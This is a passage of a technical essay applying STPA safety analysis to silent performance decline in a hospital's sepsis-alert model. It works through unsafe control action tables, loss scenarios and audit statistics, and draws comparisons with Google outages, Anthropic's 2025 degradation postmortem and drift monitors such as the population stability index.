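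| **Committee withdraws the model or has it retrained** | UCA-7: Committee does not withdraw or retrain the model when it flags fewer than 75% of septic patients across the hospital in a month, or fewer than 65% on a ward over three months [H-1.1] | UCA-8: Committee withdraws the model when a ward has no other sepsis screening [H-1]<br>UCA-9: Committee puts a retrained version into use when its training records predate the current assay [H-1.1] | UCA-10: Committee withdraws or retrains the model more than 30 days after detection falls below the minimum [H-1.1]<br>UCA-11: Committee puts a retrained version into use before resetting the alert threshold for it [H-1.1, H-3] | UCA-12: Committee ends a withdrawal while the model would still flag fewer than 75% of septic patients [H-1.1]<br>UCA-13: Committee keeps the model withdrawn after a ward has stopped its own screening [H-1] |

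SC-1 allows three hours before treatment, and SC-1.2 allows one hour after staff recognise sepsis, which leaves the two hours in UCA-4. Vital signs can take up to four hours to reach the model, so it could alert the ward too late even if it never misjudged a reading.

Rismani and colleagues found that this step needed little modification for AI systems. However, whether an action was missing, late or too long often depended more on the people and organisations around the system than on technical timing. UCA-6 is an example, because an open alert is harmless on a quiet ward but takes staff away from other patients on a busy one.

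The committee's row includes hazards from both acting and not acting, as does Leveson and Thomas's analysis of a flight crew that can switch off the automatic brake unit. It is unsafe for the crew to leave the unit on when the brakes behave abnormally, or to switch it off when the brakes work and the aircraft needs the unit's anti-skid function.

### The silent cases

Before the laboratory changed its assay, the model missed 40 septic patients a month, and each miss was an instance of UCA-1 if no clinician had recognised the patient's sepsis. After the change, it missed 90. UCA-1 occurs with both a healthy and a degraded model, though more often with the degraded one. UCA-7 occurs only with the degraded model, because the committee could safely keep the model in use when it detected 80% of septic patients, but not when it detected 55%.

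UCA-7 is also easy to miss because it consists of not acting. Nobody thinks of leaving the model running as a decision, so no log records it.

UCA-9 and UCA-12 are easy to miss for a different reason. Retraining a model or bringing it back after a review looks diligent, and the hospital would have a record of both. They are unsafe because of a fact the committee may not know, such as which assay produced the training records.

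Google had a similar case in ordinary software, which Holthaus describes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. A program received bad feedback from another program and scheduled an unsafe action for 30 days later. No engineer was monitoring the indicators of what was coming, and the action caused an outage. A UCA table would have an entry for the program, which provided the action, and another for the engineers, who didn't cancel it. The outage revealed the problem, but there is no set date on which the hospital model's misses will become obvious.

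### Listing the contexts

A team working by intuition will probably think of withdrawing a bad model but may overlook the ward that has no other screening. In Thomas's method, the analyst instead splits the context into variables, lists the values each can take, forms every combination, and judges whether providing or not providing the action in each would lead to a hazard. Variables with *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ values produce *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ contexts to judge.

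The variables come from the hazards. In Thomas's example of a train door, one hazard is that the doors open while the train is moving or not at a station, so the train's motion and position must be variables. The decision to withdraw the sepsis model has three variables: the detection rate (from H-1.1), whether the wards screen patients by hand (from H-1), and whether alerts keep urgent patients waiting (from H-3). With two values each, they give eight contexts. The table assumes that hand screening, where wards are doing it, is good enough to replace the alerts.

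| Context | Detection | Hand screening | Alerts delay urgent patients | Hazard if committee withdraws the model | Hazard if committee leaves it in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At or above minimum | Running | No | None | None |
| 2 | At or above minimum | Running | Yes | None | H-3 |
| 3 | At or above minimum | Stopped | No | H-1 | None |
| 4 | At or above minimum | Stopped | Yes | H-1 | H-3 |
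| 5 | Below minimum | Running | No | None | H-1.1 |
| 6 | Below minimum | Running | Yes | None | H-1.1, H-3 |
| 7 | Below minimum | Stopped | No | H-1 | H-1.1 |
| 8 | Below minimum | Stopped | Yes | H-1 | H-1.1, H-3 |

Contexts 5 and 6 are classed as hazardous even though nurses who screen every patient by hand would find many of the patients the model misses. This is because a UCA assumes worst-case conditions, and on a busy night those nurses might rely on the alerts after all. Similarly, in Thomas's tables for a nuclear plant's steam valve, whether other systems can cool the reactor affects whether it is safe to close the valve, but leaving it open during a leak is hazardous either way.

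In context 7, the assay has changed and the ward has given up hand screening, so both choices are hazardous. If the committee leaves the model in use, the ward relies on alerts that miss 45% of septic patients, and if it withdraws the model, the ward has no screening.

Thomas gives a formal test for such conflicts. For a given controller and control action, let *HP*(*c*) be true if providing the action in context *c* leads to a hazard, and *HNP*(*c*) if not providing it does. Let *R*(*c*) be true if the controller is required to provide the action. A safe set of requirements must satisfy two conditions in every context:

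*HP*(*c*) ⇒ not *R*(*c*)

*HNP*(*c*) ⇒ *R*(*c*)

If *HP* and *HNP* are both true, no *R* can satisfy both conditions. This happens in contexts 4, 7 and 8. In contexts 2, 5 and 6 the committee must withdraw the model, in context 3 it must not, and in context 1 it may do either.

A computer can find these conflicts but usually can't resolve them. In Thomas's train example, a conflict arises when there is a fire on board while the train is moving, because opening the doors and keeping them shut both endanger the passengers. He suggests looking beyond the door controller for a solution, such as letting passengers escape into the next carriage and having the train brake.

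The hospital's solution is to restart hand screening, which moves the ward from context 7 to context 5, and then withdraw the model. But the committee can't order the wards to restart hand screening, because the control structure has no arrow from the committee to the wards. This missing control action is easy to overlook until someone has to fill in context 7.

Enumeration also shows what information each controller needs. Thomas argues that a controller's process model must contain at least the variables in its hazardous contexts. The monthly alert count includes none of the three variables in the table, so the committee can't tell context 1, where it may leave the model alone, from context 5, where it must act.

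The table needs more columns to cover timing. In context 5, withdrawal is the right action, but every month of delay adds 50 missed patients. Thomas recommends replacing vague timing with a definite state where possible. He rewrites "captures the space vehicle too early" as capturing it while its thrusters are on, which an engineer can design against. Similarly, instead of saying that a committee has the model retrained "too early", it is better to say that it does so while the hospital has too few confirmed sepsis cases measured with the new assay.

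### The size of the tables and what they leave out

Each additional two-valued variable doubles the table, so ten such variables would produce 1,024 contexts. Thomas's methods for keeping the table manageable include merging contexts that differ only in a variable that doesn't matter. In the hospital table, whether withdrawal is hazardous depends only on hand screening, so that column needs only two rows. Analysts can also use broad variables, such as "emergency" for anything that requires passengers to leave the train, and specify the kinds of emergency later.

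Continuous quantities need a cut-off taken from the hazard. For a train door, the only thing that matters about speed is whether it is zero. The sepsis model's detection rate has no such natural boundary, so nobody could fill in the table's detection column without the 75% and 65% minimums that the hospital chose when it wrote SC-1.1.

Analysts still use the method. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes context tables, one for each control action, and a software tool, PASTA, that supports both these tables and informally written contexts.

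Thomas acknowledges that the method still relies on the analyst to identify the relevant variables. The hospital's table would cover an unforeseen assay change, because "detection below minimum" includes a fall from any cause. But the committee could act only after the model had begun to miss more patients. If the analyst added a variable for whether the laboratory still uses the assay the model was trained on, the table would grow to 16 contexts, and the committee could be required to act on or before the day of the switch.

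### When errors are normal

A well-designed brake unit can avoid ever braking during a normal take-off, but a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) makes some errors even when it works as well as expected. The statement "the model gives a wrong output" is therefore true of every classifier in every month, and it implies that the model must never be wrong, a constraint nobody can meet.

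UCAs of this kind are easy to write. Rismani and colleagues give the example of an incorrect alarm that misleads a physician. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems built on machine learning, gives the example of a check on a model's output that suppresses correct answers. Both are real dangers, but any alarm will sometimes be incorrect, and any such check will probably suppress some correct answers. Worst-case reasoning doesn't help distinguish a healthy system from a degraded one, because a missed patient can die whether the model misses 40 patients a month or 90.

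One remedy is to describe the context by the state of the world, not the model's input, as UCA-1 does by referring to a patient with sepsis. Suppose the analyst had written "the model does not raise an alert when the marker reading is high". After the assay change, fewer septic patients have high readings, so this UCA would occur less often even though more septic patients went without an alert. Referring to the patient avoids this problem and lets the analyst pick out the errors that matter. If clinicians recognise half of the missed patients anyway, UCA-1 occurs 20 times a month with the old assay and 45 times with the new one.

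However, nobody can check a context like this when the alert is due, because the diagnosis comes later or never. The model can't supply the answer either, because it has only its estimate of whether the patient has sepsis, and that estimate is what went wrong. UCA-1 also remains true of a healthy model, since 20 cases a month is not zero.

Setting a tolerable rate solves that problem. "The model flags fewer than 75% of septic patients in a month" is false at 80% and true at 55%, and the hospital can check it once it has the confirmed cases. However, the hospital then needs to justify the 75% threshold, which STPA doesn't supply because it assigns no probabilities. At that threshold, the model can miss 50 of the 200 septic patients each month, ten more than when the hospital approved it, without a UCA occurring, even if some of those patients die.

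A rate also fits awkwardly into the five-part form because it describes a month of alerts, and no single alert can be "below 75%". The model is an odd source for such a UCA as well, since it has no information about its own detection rate and couldn't correct a low one.

The analyst can instead assign the UCA to whoever relies on the model's output. For the wards, it might be "clinicians do not examine a patient with sepsis within two hours of the patient meeting the clinical criteria, when no alert is open". In the next step, the analyst then examines the model's error as a possible cause of the clinicians' unsafe action. This makes sense because clinicians can act without waiting for an alert, and because the analysis then includes how much the ward depends on the model.

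But the resulting constraint requires clinicians to examine septic patients in time even without an alert. Since they don't know in advance who has sepsis, they would have to screen everyone, which is the work the model was meant to save. The constraint could also make nurses answerable for a decline in the model's performance that nobody had told them about, and reduce the pressure on the vendor to improve the model. If the output goes straight to another program, that program may have no independent information to help it catch the error.

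UCA-7 combines a tolerable rate with a source, the committee, that can act on it. The committee makes decisions about the model as a whole, so a monthly figure is more useful to it than to the model or a nurse with one patient. UCA-1 is still worth keeping, because a rate gives no reason to ask which missed patients were in danger.

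## Tracing how degradation arises and goes unnoticed

The UCA table lists what the hospital must prevent, but not how it could happen. In STPA's fourth step, the analyst describes the causes in loss scenarios, which cover both what could lead to an unsafe control action and what could stop a safe one from having its intended effect. The hospital most needs an explanation for UCA-7, in which the committee leaves the sepsis model in use after its detection rate has fallen below the minimum.

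### Four classes of loss scenario

Leveson and Thomas ask why a controller might act unsafely and why a safe control action might still end in a hazard. An unsafe action can come from the controller's behaviour or from its feedback. A safe action can go wrong on its way to the controlled process or in the process itself. This gives four classes of scenario. Slides from the STAMP Workshop show them on four copies of the same control loop.

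| Where the problem lies | Operating loop (model alerts clinicians) | Upkeep loop (committee manages model) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller behaves unsafely despite adequate feedback | The alert threshold suits last year's patients, and a septic patient scores just below it | The committee sees a detection rate of 72% but waits, because its procedures only mention software errors |
| Feedback is wrong, late or missing | The new assay gives a lower marker value for a septic patient | The committee receives the number of alerts but not the detection rate |
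| Control action is not carried out | The alert goes to the phone of a nurse who has gone home | The committee withdraws the model, but the IT department leaves it running on one ward |
| Controlled process responds unexpectedly | A doctor closes the alert unread, because most alerts are false | The committee lowers the threshold to catch more cases, and staff swamped with alerts respond to fewer of them |

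In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) wants a formal structure for this step so that new practitioners don't get stuck and reviewers can find gaps. The handbook has analysts work backward from each UCA, but Thomas now prefers to work top down, partly to avoid writing the same scenario repeatedly. Thomas's earlier version, *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, starts with a few high-level scenarios and is meant to make the results depend less on who does the analysis.

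Within each class, Leveson and Thomas list typical causes, several of which apply well to learned systems. A control algorithm may be sound at first and become inadequate as conditions change. A sensor may report something correct but misleading. For example, if an aircraft's wheels lock on the runway, the wheel-speed sensor correctly reads zero while the aircraft is still sliding.

The controller can also misinterpret accurate feedback. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* gives the example of a program that should remove a bad software release. The program misreads the state of the servers, records that the correct release is running, and so lets an outage continue.

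When feedback is missing, software may fall back on a default value. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft collision-avoidance system that starts up with values suited to an aircraft on the ground. Pilots can restart it in the air, where those values may be wrong. The sepsis model would have a similar weakness if its software replaced missing laboratory results with the average for all patients. A septic patient whose blood nobody had tested would then get a normal-looking score, with no error message.

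Commands can also take effect at the wrong time. In another of Leveson and Thomas's cases, people in a cockpit ordered the bomb bay door to close while a mechanical interlock held it open for maintenance. The command stayed pending for several hours. When a maintenance worker released the interlock, the door closed and killed the worker.

### From a list of causes to a scenario

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is to list single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "delayed feedback", instead of writing scenarios. A list doesn't show how causes combine, and it turns the exercise back into a failure mode and effects analysis. They also consider a scenario unfinished until it explains any bad feedback. For example, if the brake unit receives no touchdown signal, the scenario must include the reason, such as wheels sliding on a wet runway or a filter delaying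 the reading.

For UCA-1, in which the model raises no alert for a patient with unrecognised sepsis, a finished scenario might read:

> A patient has sepsis that no clinician has recognised. The laboratory measures the blood marker with its new assay, which reads lower than the old one at high concentrations. The model still uses the old scale because the laboratory's change procedure requires notifying doctors but not the owners of software that reads the results. The model's risk estimate therefore stays below the threshold, and it raises no alert [UCA-1]. The patient stays untreated past the time limit [H-1].

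The sentence about the change procedure is the most useful because it identifies something someone at the hospital can change. A scenario that stopped at "the model underestimates the risk" would leave the hospital with little to do except ask for a better model.

The scenario for UCA-7 requires three causes together: a nearly steady alert count, no detection rate and no notice of the new assay. The steady alert count would be harmless if the committee had the detection rate, and the missing rate would matter less if the laboratory had announced the assay.

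The staff who handle the alerts are unlikely to notice the decline. About 2.8 of every 20 alerts were right with the old assay, and about 2 are right with the new one. A nurse would have to keep careful records to see that difference, and the patients the model misses never appear among the alerts. Leveson and Thomas describe this problem in their notes on human controllers, writing that automation may fail so gracefully that the person in charge doesn't notice until late.

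They warn that their lists of causes are almost certainly incomplete, and recommend including experts on the system's design and operation. Here, the four classes lead the analyst to examine the blood marker's path into the model, but only someone who knows the laboratory is likely to mention that the laboratory replaces assays.

### Ashby's four conditions

Ashby's four conditions for control (goal, action, model and observability) give another way to sort these causes. "Model" here means the controller's representation of what it controls, which for the hospital's alert program is the relation it has learned between patients' readings and sepsis. The table lists each form of silent degradation under the condition it breaks.

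| Form of degradation | Condition broken | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Model | Patients who were rare in the training data become common, and the learned relation fits them poorly |
| Concept drift | Model | The same readings now indicate a different risk of sepsis |
| Change in upstream data | Observability | A value arrives on a different scale, so the model no longer gets a true reading of the patient |
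| Proxy label | Goal | The model predicts whether staff suspect an infection, when the hospital wants to know who has sepsis |
| Alerts that alter later training data | Observability | Developers can't separate the signs of sepsis in the records from the effects of earlier alerts |

Some of these placements are debatable. A model trained on a proxy label does have a goal, though not the hospital's. The new assay could also go under "model", since its statistical effect includes concept drift. The choice matters mainly because it affects which remedy a team considers. A team that blames the model will want to retrain it, while one that blames the observation may simply convert the new readings to the old scale.

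None of the five forms violates the action condition. A missing control action can still prolong the harm after someone notices it, as when the committee can't order a ward to restart hand screening.

All five forms begin with a broken condition in how the model is made or used, but they go unnoticed only if the upkeep loop also lacks observability. If the committee had an accurate detection rate every week, the new assay would still cause missed cases, but the committee would soon know about them.

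### Google's 2021 quota incident

Falzone and Treynor Sloss's USENIX article describes an incident at Google in which two observability problems combined in this way. Google uses quotas to limit the computing resources that some of its internal software services can use. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. Reducing a quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action.

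In 2021 the rightsizer received incorrect figures for a critical service's resource usage. Working as designed, it used those figures to calculate a new quota far below the service's real usage.

As a precaution against mistakes of this kind, Google's system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene if the new quota was wrong. But it notified nobody of the pending change. The service was in danger throughout those weeks, and no one was looking for the problem. Then the reduction took effect and caused a major outage.

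The rightsizer had a goal, a way to act and a rule for relating usage to need, but it couldn't observe the real usage. The weeks of delay before the reduction gave no protection, because the people who could have cancelled it received no message that it was pending.

Google's engineers had put a lot of work into the algorithm that adjusts quotas. They understood the usage calculation less well, which combined several data collectors with complicated aggregation. This imbalance often starts during design, when, Holthaus reports, most software developers spend less time, if any, on the feedback path.

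Google published more technical detail about a very similar outage. On 14 December 2020, Gmail, YouTube and other services went down for 47 minutes (Bergen and Grant, 2020, *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system*). Google's incident report, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), traces the outage to October, when engineers registered the user ID service with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place. Those parts reported the service's usage as zero. When a grace period ended, automated systems cut the quota, and the service's database could no longer accept updates. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but none covered a reported load of zero for a single service. Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't name the service in the 2021 incident, and it is unclear whether the two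 accounts describe the same event.

The rightsizer incident and the hospital case have the same structure, although Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't describe the rightsizer as a learned model and nothing in the incident depends on machine learning. In both, a program acts as designed on a misleading input, and the people overseeing it have time to intervene but no information that would prompt them to. The laboratory's new assay corresponds to the wrong usage figures, and the missing detection rate corresponds to the missing notice.

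The hospital's problem is harder to confirm and harder to notice than the quota error. An engineer who suspected the rightsizer could have checked it immediately by comparing the new quota with the service's real usage. To check the sepsis model, the hospital has to find out which patients had sepsis, which takes clinical judgement and time. The quota cut also caused an outage that nobody could overlook, while the additional patients the model misses are spread across wards and months.

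### How a small audit hides a decline

Suppose the hospital fills the gap in its upkeep loop. Reviewing all 200 septic patients a month is too much work, so a specialist reviews 20 confirmed cases chosen at random and records whether the model flagged each one. Suppose also that detection has fallen from 80% to 72%, perhaps because the mix of patients has changed. This fall is much smaller than the one the new assay caused, but it puts detection below the 75% minimum.

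The audit will fluctuate by chance. If the true detection rate is *p*, the standard error of the rate measured in *n* cases, which is its typical chance deviation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For *p* = 0.80, this equals 0.4/√*n*. With one month's 20 cases, it is 8.9 percentage points, so a real fall of 8 points is smaller than the usual noise. A common rule of thumb is to take a change seriously once it reaches two standard errors. The number of cases needed for that follows from

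0.08 = 2 × 0.4/√*n*, so √*n* = 10 and *n* = 100.

At 20 cases a month, this takes five months. The model misses 16 more patients a month at 72% than at 80%, so about 80 more patients go without an alert in that time.

| Months of audit | Cases reviewed | Two standard errors (percentage points) | Additional patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17.9 | 16 |
| 2 | 40 | 12.6 | 32 |
| 3 | 60 | 10.3 | 48 |
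| 5 | 100 | 8.0 | 80 |
| 15 | 300 | 4.6 | 240 |

Five months is also optimistic. After 100 cases, the expected fall only just reaches the two-standard-error line, so the measured fall has a roughly even chance of crossing it. The hospital needs about 300 cases, or fifteen months of auditing, for a nine-in-ten chance, plus time to review records and wait for the next committee meeting.

Showing that the model has breached its minimum is even harder. The gap between 72% and 75% is only 3 points, so by the same rule it takes about 830 cases, or nearly three and a half years of auditing, to reach two standard errors. A committee that required this level of proof before withdrawing the model would commit UCA-7 for most of that time, even though its procedure would look careful. Reviewing all 200 cases in a month would show exactly whether the model met the minimum that month, but it would take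 ten times the work.

The audit detects large, sudden changes more easily. A fall from 80% to 55% reaches two standard errors after about 10 cases, so the committee would probably see the effect of the new assay in the first month. Gradual decline is the hardest to see. If detection falls by one point a month for eight months, the model misses 72 more patients over that period. But a committee that compares each month's audit only with the previous one has to notice a one-point change in figures that differ by about 13 points by chance.

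### How treatment distorts the audit

A larger audit reduces chance variation but doesn't correct the bias that arises because alerts influence who gets recorded as septic.

Suppose that, because alerts prompt testing, the records capture 95% of the septic patients the model flags but only 70% of those it misses. At a true detection rate of 72%, the model flags 144 of the 200 septic patients and misses 56. The records then contain about 137 of the flagged patients and 39 of the missed ones, so the measured rate is 137/176, or about 78%. The audit therefore places the model above its 75% minimum when it has actually fallen below. Reviewing more cases would not correct this error, and it would make the committee more confident in the wrong figure.

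Successful treatment instead lowers the measured detection rate, because patients who recover early enough never meet the criteria for sepsis. If this happens to 30 of the 160 patients flagged by a model that has not degraded, and the records are otherwise complete, they will contain 130 flagged cases and 40 missed ones. The measured detection rate is then 76.5% instead of 80%.

This second effect can make the model appear to improve when care gets worse. If staff respond more slowly and treatment starts later, fewer patients recover before meeting the criteria, and more of the flagged patients enter the records as septic. The measured rate then rises from 76.5% towards 80%, although the model hasn't changed. The two biases can also cancel out, so a steady figure doesn't show that either is small. In STPA terms, the committee now receives its feedback on time, but the feedback is wrong, and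 its error depends on how ward staff behave.

### Claude's degraded responses in 2025

Feedback problems of this kind also affect language-model services. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of responses from Claude, the AI company Anthropic's family of language models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the case in detail but doesn't use STPA, so the classification below is an interpretation of its text. Parts of the system were faulty, so this wasn't silent degradation in the strict sense. The case is still relevant because the service kept answering requests while the quality of some answers fell, and Anthropic took weeks to work out why.

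In this reading, the controller is Anthropic's engineering team and the controlled process is the running service. The team's main unsafe control action was leaving a degraded configuration in use, which resembles UCA-7. One of the bugs began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix thirty days later, on 4 September.

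Missing and noisy feedback explains much of the delay. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its own evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems occurred. The bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. On Amazon's cloud platform, for example, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

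The early decline would have been hard to measure, by the same arithmetic as in the sepsis audit. In an invented example, a model passes 80% of an evaluation's tasks normally but only 30% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall pass rate falls by 0.4 percentage points, and it takes about 40,000 tasks for that drop to reach two standard errors. This assumes that the evaluation runs on the live service, where the faulty routing would affect it. Anthropic ran regular evaluations but was not yet running them continuously on its production systems.

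On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the service's load balancing. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-input servers, and at the worst hour, on 31 August, misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. This fits the class in which the controlled process responds unexpectedly, because a routine change had a harmful effect on a system that already contained a routing error. With the same invented pass rates, misrouting 16% of requests would lower the overall rate by 8 points, and 100 tasks on the live service would have been enough for that drop to reach two standard errors.

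The problem also affected users unevenly, so, as with the cancer ward, a small change in the overall rate could hide a large one for a particular group. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

A separate bug fits the class in which a control action is not carried out as given. Claude chooses each word by calculating probabilities for the candidates and sampling from the most likely ones. The engineers' code used a fast approximate method to find those candidates. The compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, had a bug that affected this method. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), the method sometimes returned completely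 wrong candidates instead of the most likely ones.

A workaround from December 2024 had been masking this bug without the engineers' knowledge. In late August they removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. That mistaken belief belongs to the controller class, as does their response to a surge of complaints on 29 August, which they didn't immediately connect to the load-balancing change made the same day.

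The remaining bug was a misconfiguration that engineers deployed on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should rarely appear, so an English question might get an answer with Thai characters. Anthropic explains this effect but not how the misconfiguration came about or got through Anthropic's checks, so the scenario is unfinished by Leveson and Thomas's standard.

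After the first fixes, the team still did not know every model that had been affected. On 9 September, Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quoted a company notice that listed two issues as resolved, the second of them affecting the models Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, a status update in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the second issue had also affected Opus 3. Engineers reversed the change for Opus 3 that day, after noticing user reports that matched the bug.

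Those reports were the feedback that eventually worked. Their growing number in late August led Anthropic to open the investigation, and specific examples helped engineers isolate the bugs. Claude's users could read a bad answer and complain about it, but when the hospital's model misses a septic patient, neither the patient nor the nurse knows that an alert should have gone out.

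## Turning scenarios into requirements, monitors and fallbacks

The hospital can't rely on complaints, so it needs its own warnings, and the loss scenarios show where to put them. Each scenario is a chain of causes, and the analyst can write a requirement that breaks the chain wherever someone at the hospital controls one of those causes.

The constraint "The laboratory must announce changes of assay" doesn't specify how anyone would find out about an unannounced change, or what they should do next. The table therefore adds a signal, someone to act on it, a deadline and a fallback. The time limits are invented, like the rest of the example.

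| | New assay | Missing blood result | No detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenario** | The laboratory switches assays, and the model still uses the old scale [UCA-1] | Nobody has tested a septic patient's blood, and the software fills in the average value [UCA-1] | The committee sees only the alert count and leaves a degraded model in use [UCA-7] |
| **Constraint** | The model must use results only from assays the vendor has tested it with | The model must not score a patient who has no marker result from the past 24 hours | The committee must receive the detection rate for the hospital and each ward every month |
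| **Signal** | A result arrives with an assay code that is not on the approved list | The newest result is more than 24 hours old, or there is none | The rate is below the minimum, or the report is late |
| **Who acts** | The program that passes results to the model | The model's software, then the patient's nurse | The committee chair |
| **Deadline** | Before the result reaches the model | At once for the software, one hour for the nurse | Seven days after the report arrives or falls due |
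| **Fallback** | The model stops scoring, and nurses screen by hand | The record shows "no score", and the nurse screens the patient by hand | Wards restart hand screening, then the committee suspends the model |

Filling in the table produces further requirements. The program can reject results from an unapproved assay only if every result carries a code for the assay that produced it, so the laboratory's software has to attach one. The program must keep the rejected result from the model but not from doctors, who still need to read it. The fallbacks also require someone with the authority to order wards to resume hand screening, which is the control action missing from the hospital's control structure. The hospital could give that authority to its director of nursing.

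The deadline in UCA-10 also conflicts with the time the review takes. The committee must not wait more than 30 days after detection falls below the minimum, but collecting and reviewing a month's cases takes two and a half months, so the limit has passed before the committee sees the figure. The hospital can speed up the review or extend the limit. Extending it to two and a half months means accepting that a fall like the one after the assay change could leave 125 more septic patients without an alert. Checking the assay code is a far smaller burden, but it guards against only this one cause.

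### Why missing feedback should trigger the fallback

The fallback for the missing detection rate applies even when the committee has no evidence that the model has got worse. This may look excessive, since reports are late for many ordinary reasons.

A committee without feedback can fall back on a default value, just as software can, and its default is usually the last figure it received. If that figure was 80%, its members will keep assuming the model is at 80%, however old the report is. Leveson and Thomas describe controllers that assume an earlier command worked because they received no feedback to the contrary. A committee that had asked the vendor for a repair could easily make the same mistake.

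A missing report may also have the same cause as the degradation. For instance, replacing the hospital's records system could interrupt the list of confirmed cases and change the model's inputs in the same week.

The simplest way to build this in is to let the model's approval expire. The committee approves the model until seven days after the next report is due. If the committee doesn't renew the approval, it lapses, so someone has to sign to keep the model running. By contrast, in Google's quota incident, the quota cut went ahead unless somebody stopped it.

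Letting approval lapse automatically at midnight could do more harm than a late report, because suspending the model on a ward with no other screening is itself an unsafe control action (UCA-8). Hand screening therefore has to start before the alerts stop. The fallback also takes up nurses' time, and if it starts every other month because a clerk is slow, people will find ways around it. The hospital would need to make the report reliable before letting approval depend on it.

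### The population stability index

Many teams would instead rely on a statistical monitor that needs no confirmed diagnoses. In banking, the most widely used one is the population stability index, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Banks use it to check whether current customers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. The analyst divides a quantity into bins and compares the expected share *e* in each bin with the actual share *a*:

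PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial change.

For the sepsis model, take two bins, "alert" and "no alert". The change of assay moves their shares from 11.4% and 88.6% to 10.9% and 89.1%:

(0.109 − 0.114) ln(0.109/0.114) + (0.891 − 0.886) ln(0.891/0.886) ≈ 0.00022 + 0.00003 = 0.00025

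This is 400 times smaller than the lower alarm level. The index would stay below that level even if the model stopped detecting sepsis altogether. With no septic patients flagged and the 980 false alerts unchanged, the alert share would be 9.8% and the index about 0.0027.

The rule of thumb ignores sample size, which du Pisanie and colleagues count among its weaknesses. They describe how to calculate a critical value by simulating many samples from the expected shares and measuring how large the index gets by chance. For two bins and 10,000 patients, the 5% critical value is about 0.0004, so one month of data from the new assay is still consistent with chance. With two months of data, the critical value halves, and the index would exceed it slightly more than half the time.

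But a test this sensitive also reacts to changes that don't matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%. They believe most practitioners would ignore such a change. At the hospital, a slightly younger group of patients could lower the alert rate by half a percentage point without any loss of detection.

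Monitoring the blood marker itself works better. Suppose 150 of the 10,000 patients have a high reading in a normal month, and 70 do after the switch. The index is still only about 0.006, because high readings are rare. But the monthly count normally varies by about 12, so chance is very unlikely to explain a fall of 80, and counting high readings would detect the change within a month.

### Changes that need confirmed outcomes

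The hospital can't tell from the count of high readings whether the laboratory has changed its assay or fewer very sick patients have arrived. Du Pisanie and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in banking. If a new lender checks everyone's credit file for marketing, every file gains an enquiry, and a model that penalises enquiries rates everyone as riskier although nobody's risk has changed. A stability test flags this just as it would flag a real change in the customers, so someone has to investigate the cause.

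Some changes cannot be detected from unlabelled data. If the distribution of inputs stays the same while the risk they indicate changes, a fixed model produces the same distribution of outputs as before, so any statistic calculated from the inputs and outputs alone will also look the same.

| Change at the hospital | Visible without diagnoses? | What confirmed cases add |
|---|---|---|
| New assay lowers high readings | Yes in the marker, barely in the alert count | How many more patients the model misses |
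| A new cancer ward opens | Yes, in blood counts and diagnoses | Whether detection is worse there |
| The same readings indicate a different risk | No, if the readings keep their distribution | The only direct evidence of the change |
| Staff order antibiotics for different reasons | Perhaps, in the number of orders | Whether the proxy label still matches sepsis |
| Alerts change who gets recorded as septic | Not reliably | Little, unless reviewers define sepsis independently of the alerts |

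Outcomes take time to confirm in every field. A bank that lends to 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% over 12 months has to wait those 12 months to compare actual defaults with the expected five. The hospital waits only weeks, but a small audit of confirmed cases can take more than a year to detect a moderate decline reliably.

Recent research mostly tries to make the label-free alarms more relevant. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that a shift in a pure-noise input changes the data but shouldn't affect accuracy, so a test on the inputs alone can be too sensitive. It proposes monitoring feature attributions, which measure how much each input contributes to a prediction. At the hospital, a shift in the blood marker would then count for more than a shift in a field the model hardly uses.

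Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, look for disagreement between slightly different versions of the same model. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

- In training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one, which makes it possible to sample many versions of the model.
- In calibration, the monitor takes batches of data resembling the training set. For each batch it finds the share of cases on which each version disagrees with the main model, and records the largest share.
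- In use, it does the same with each new batch and raises an alarm if the result is higher than nearly all the recorded values.

The versions should agree on familiar cases and disagree on cases where the training data didn't determine the answer. D3M doesn't need the training data once the model is in use, which would suit a hospital that bought its model from a vendor.

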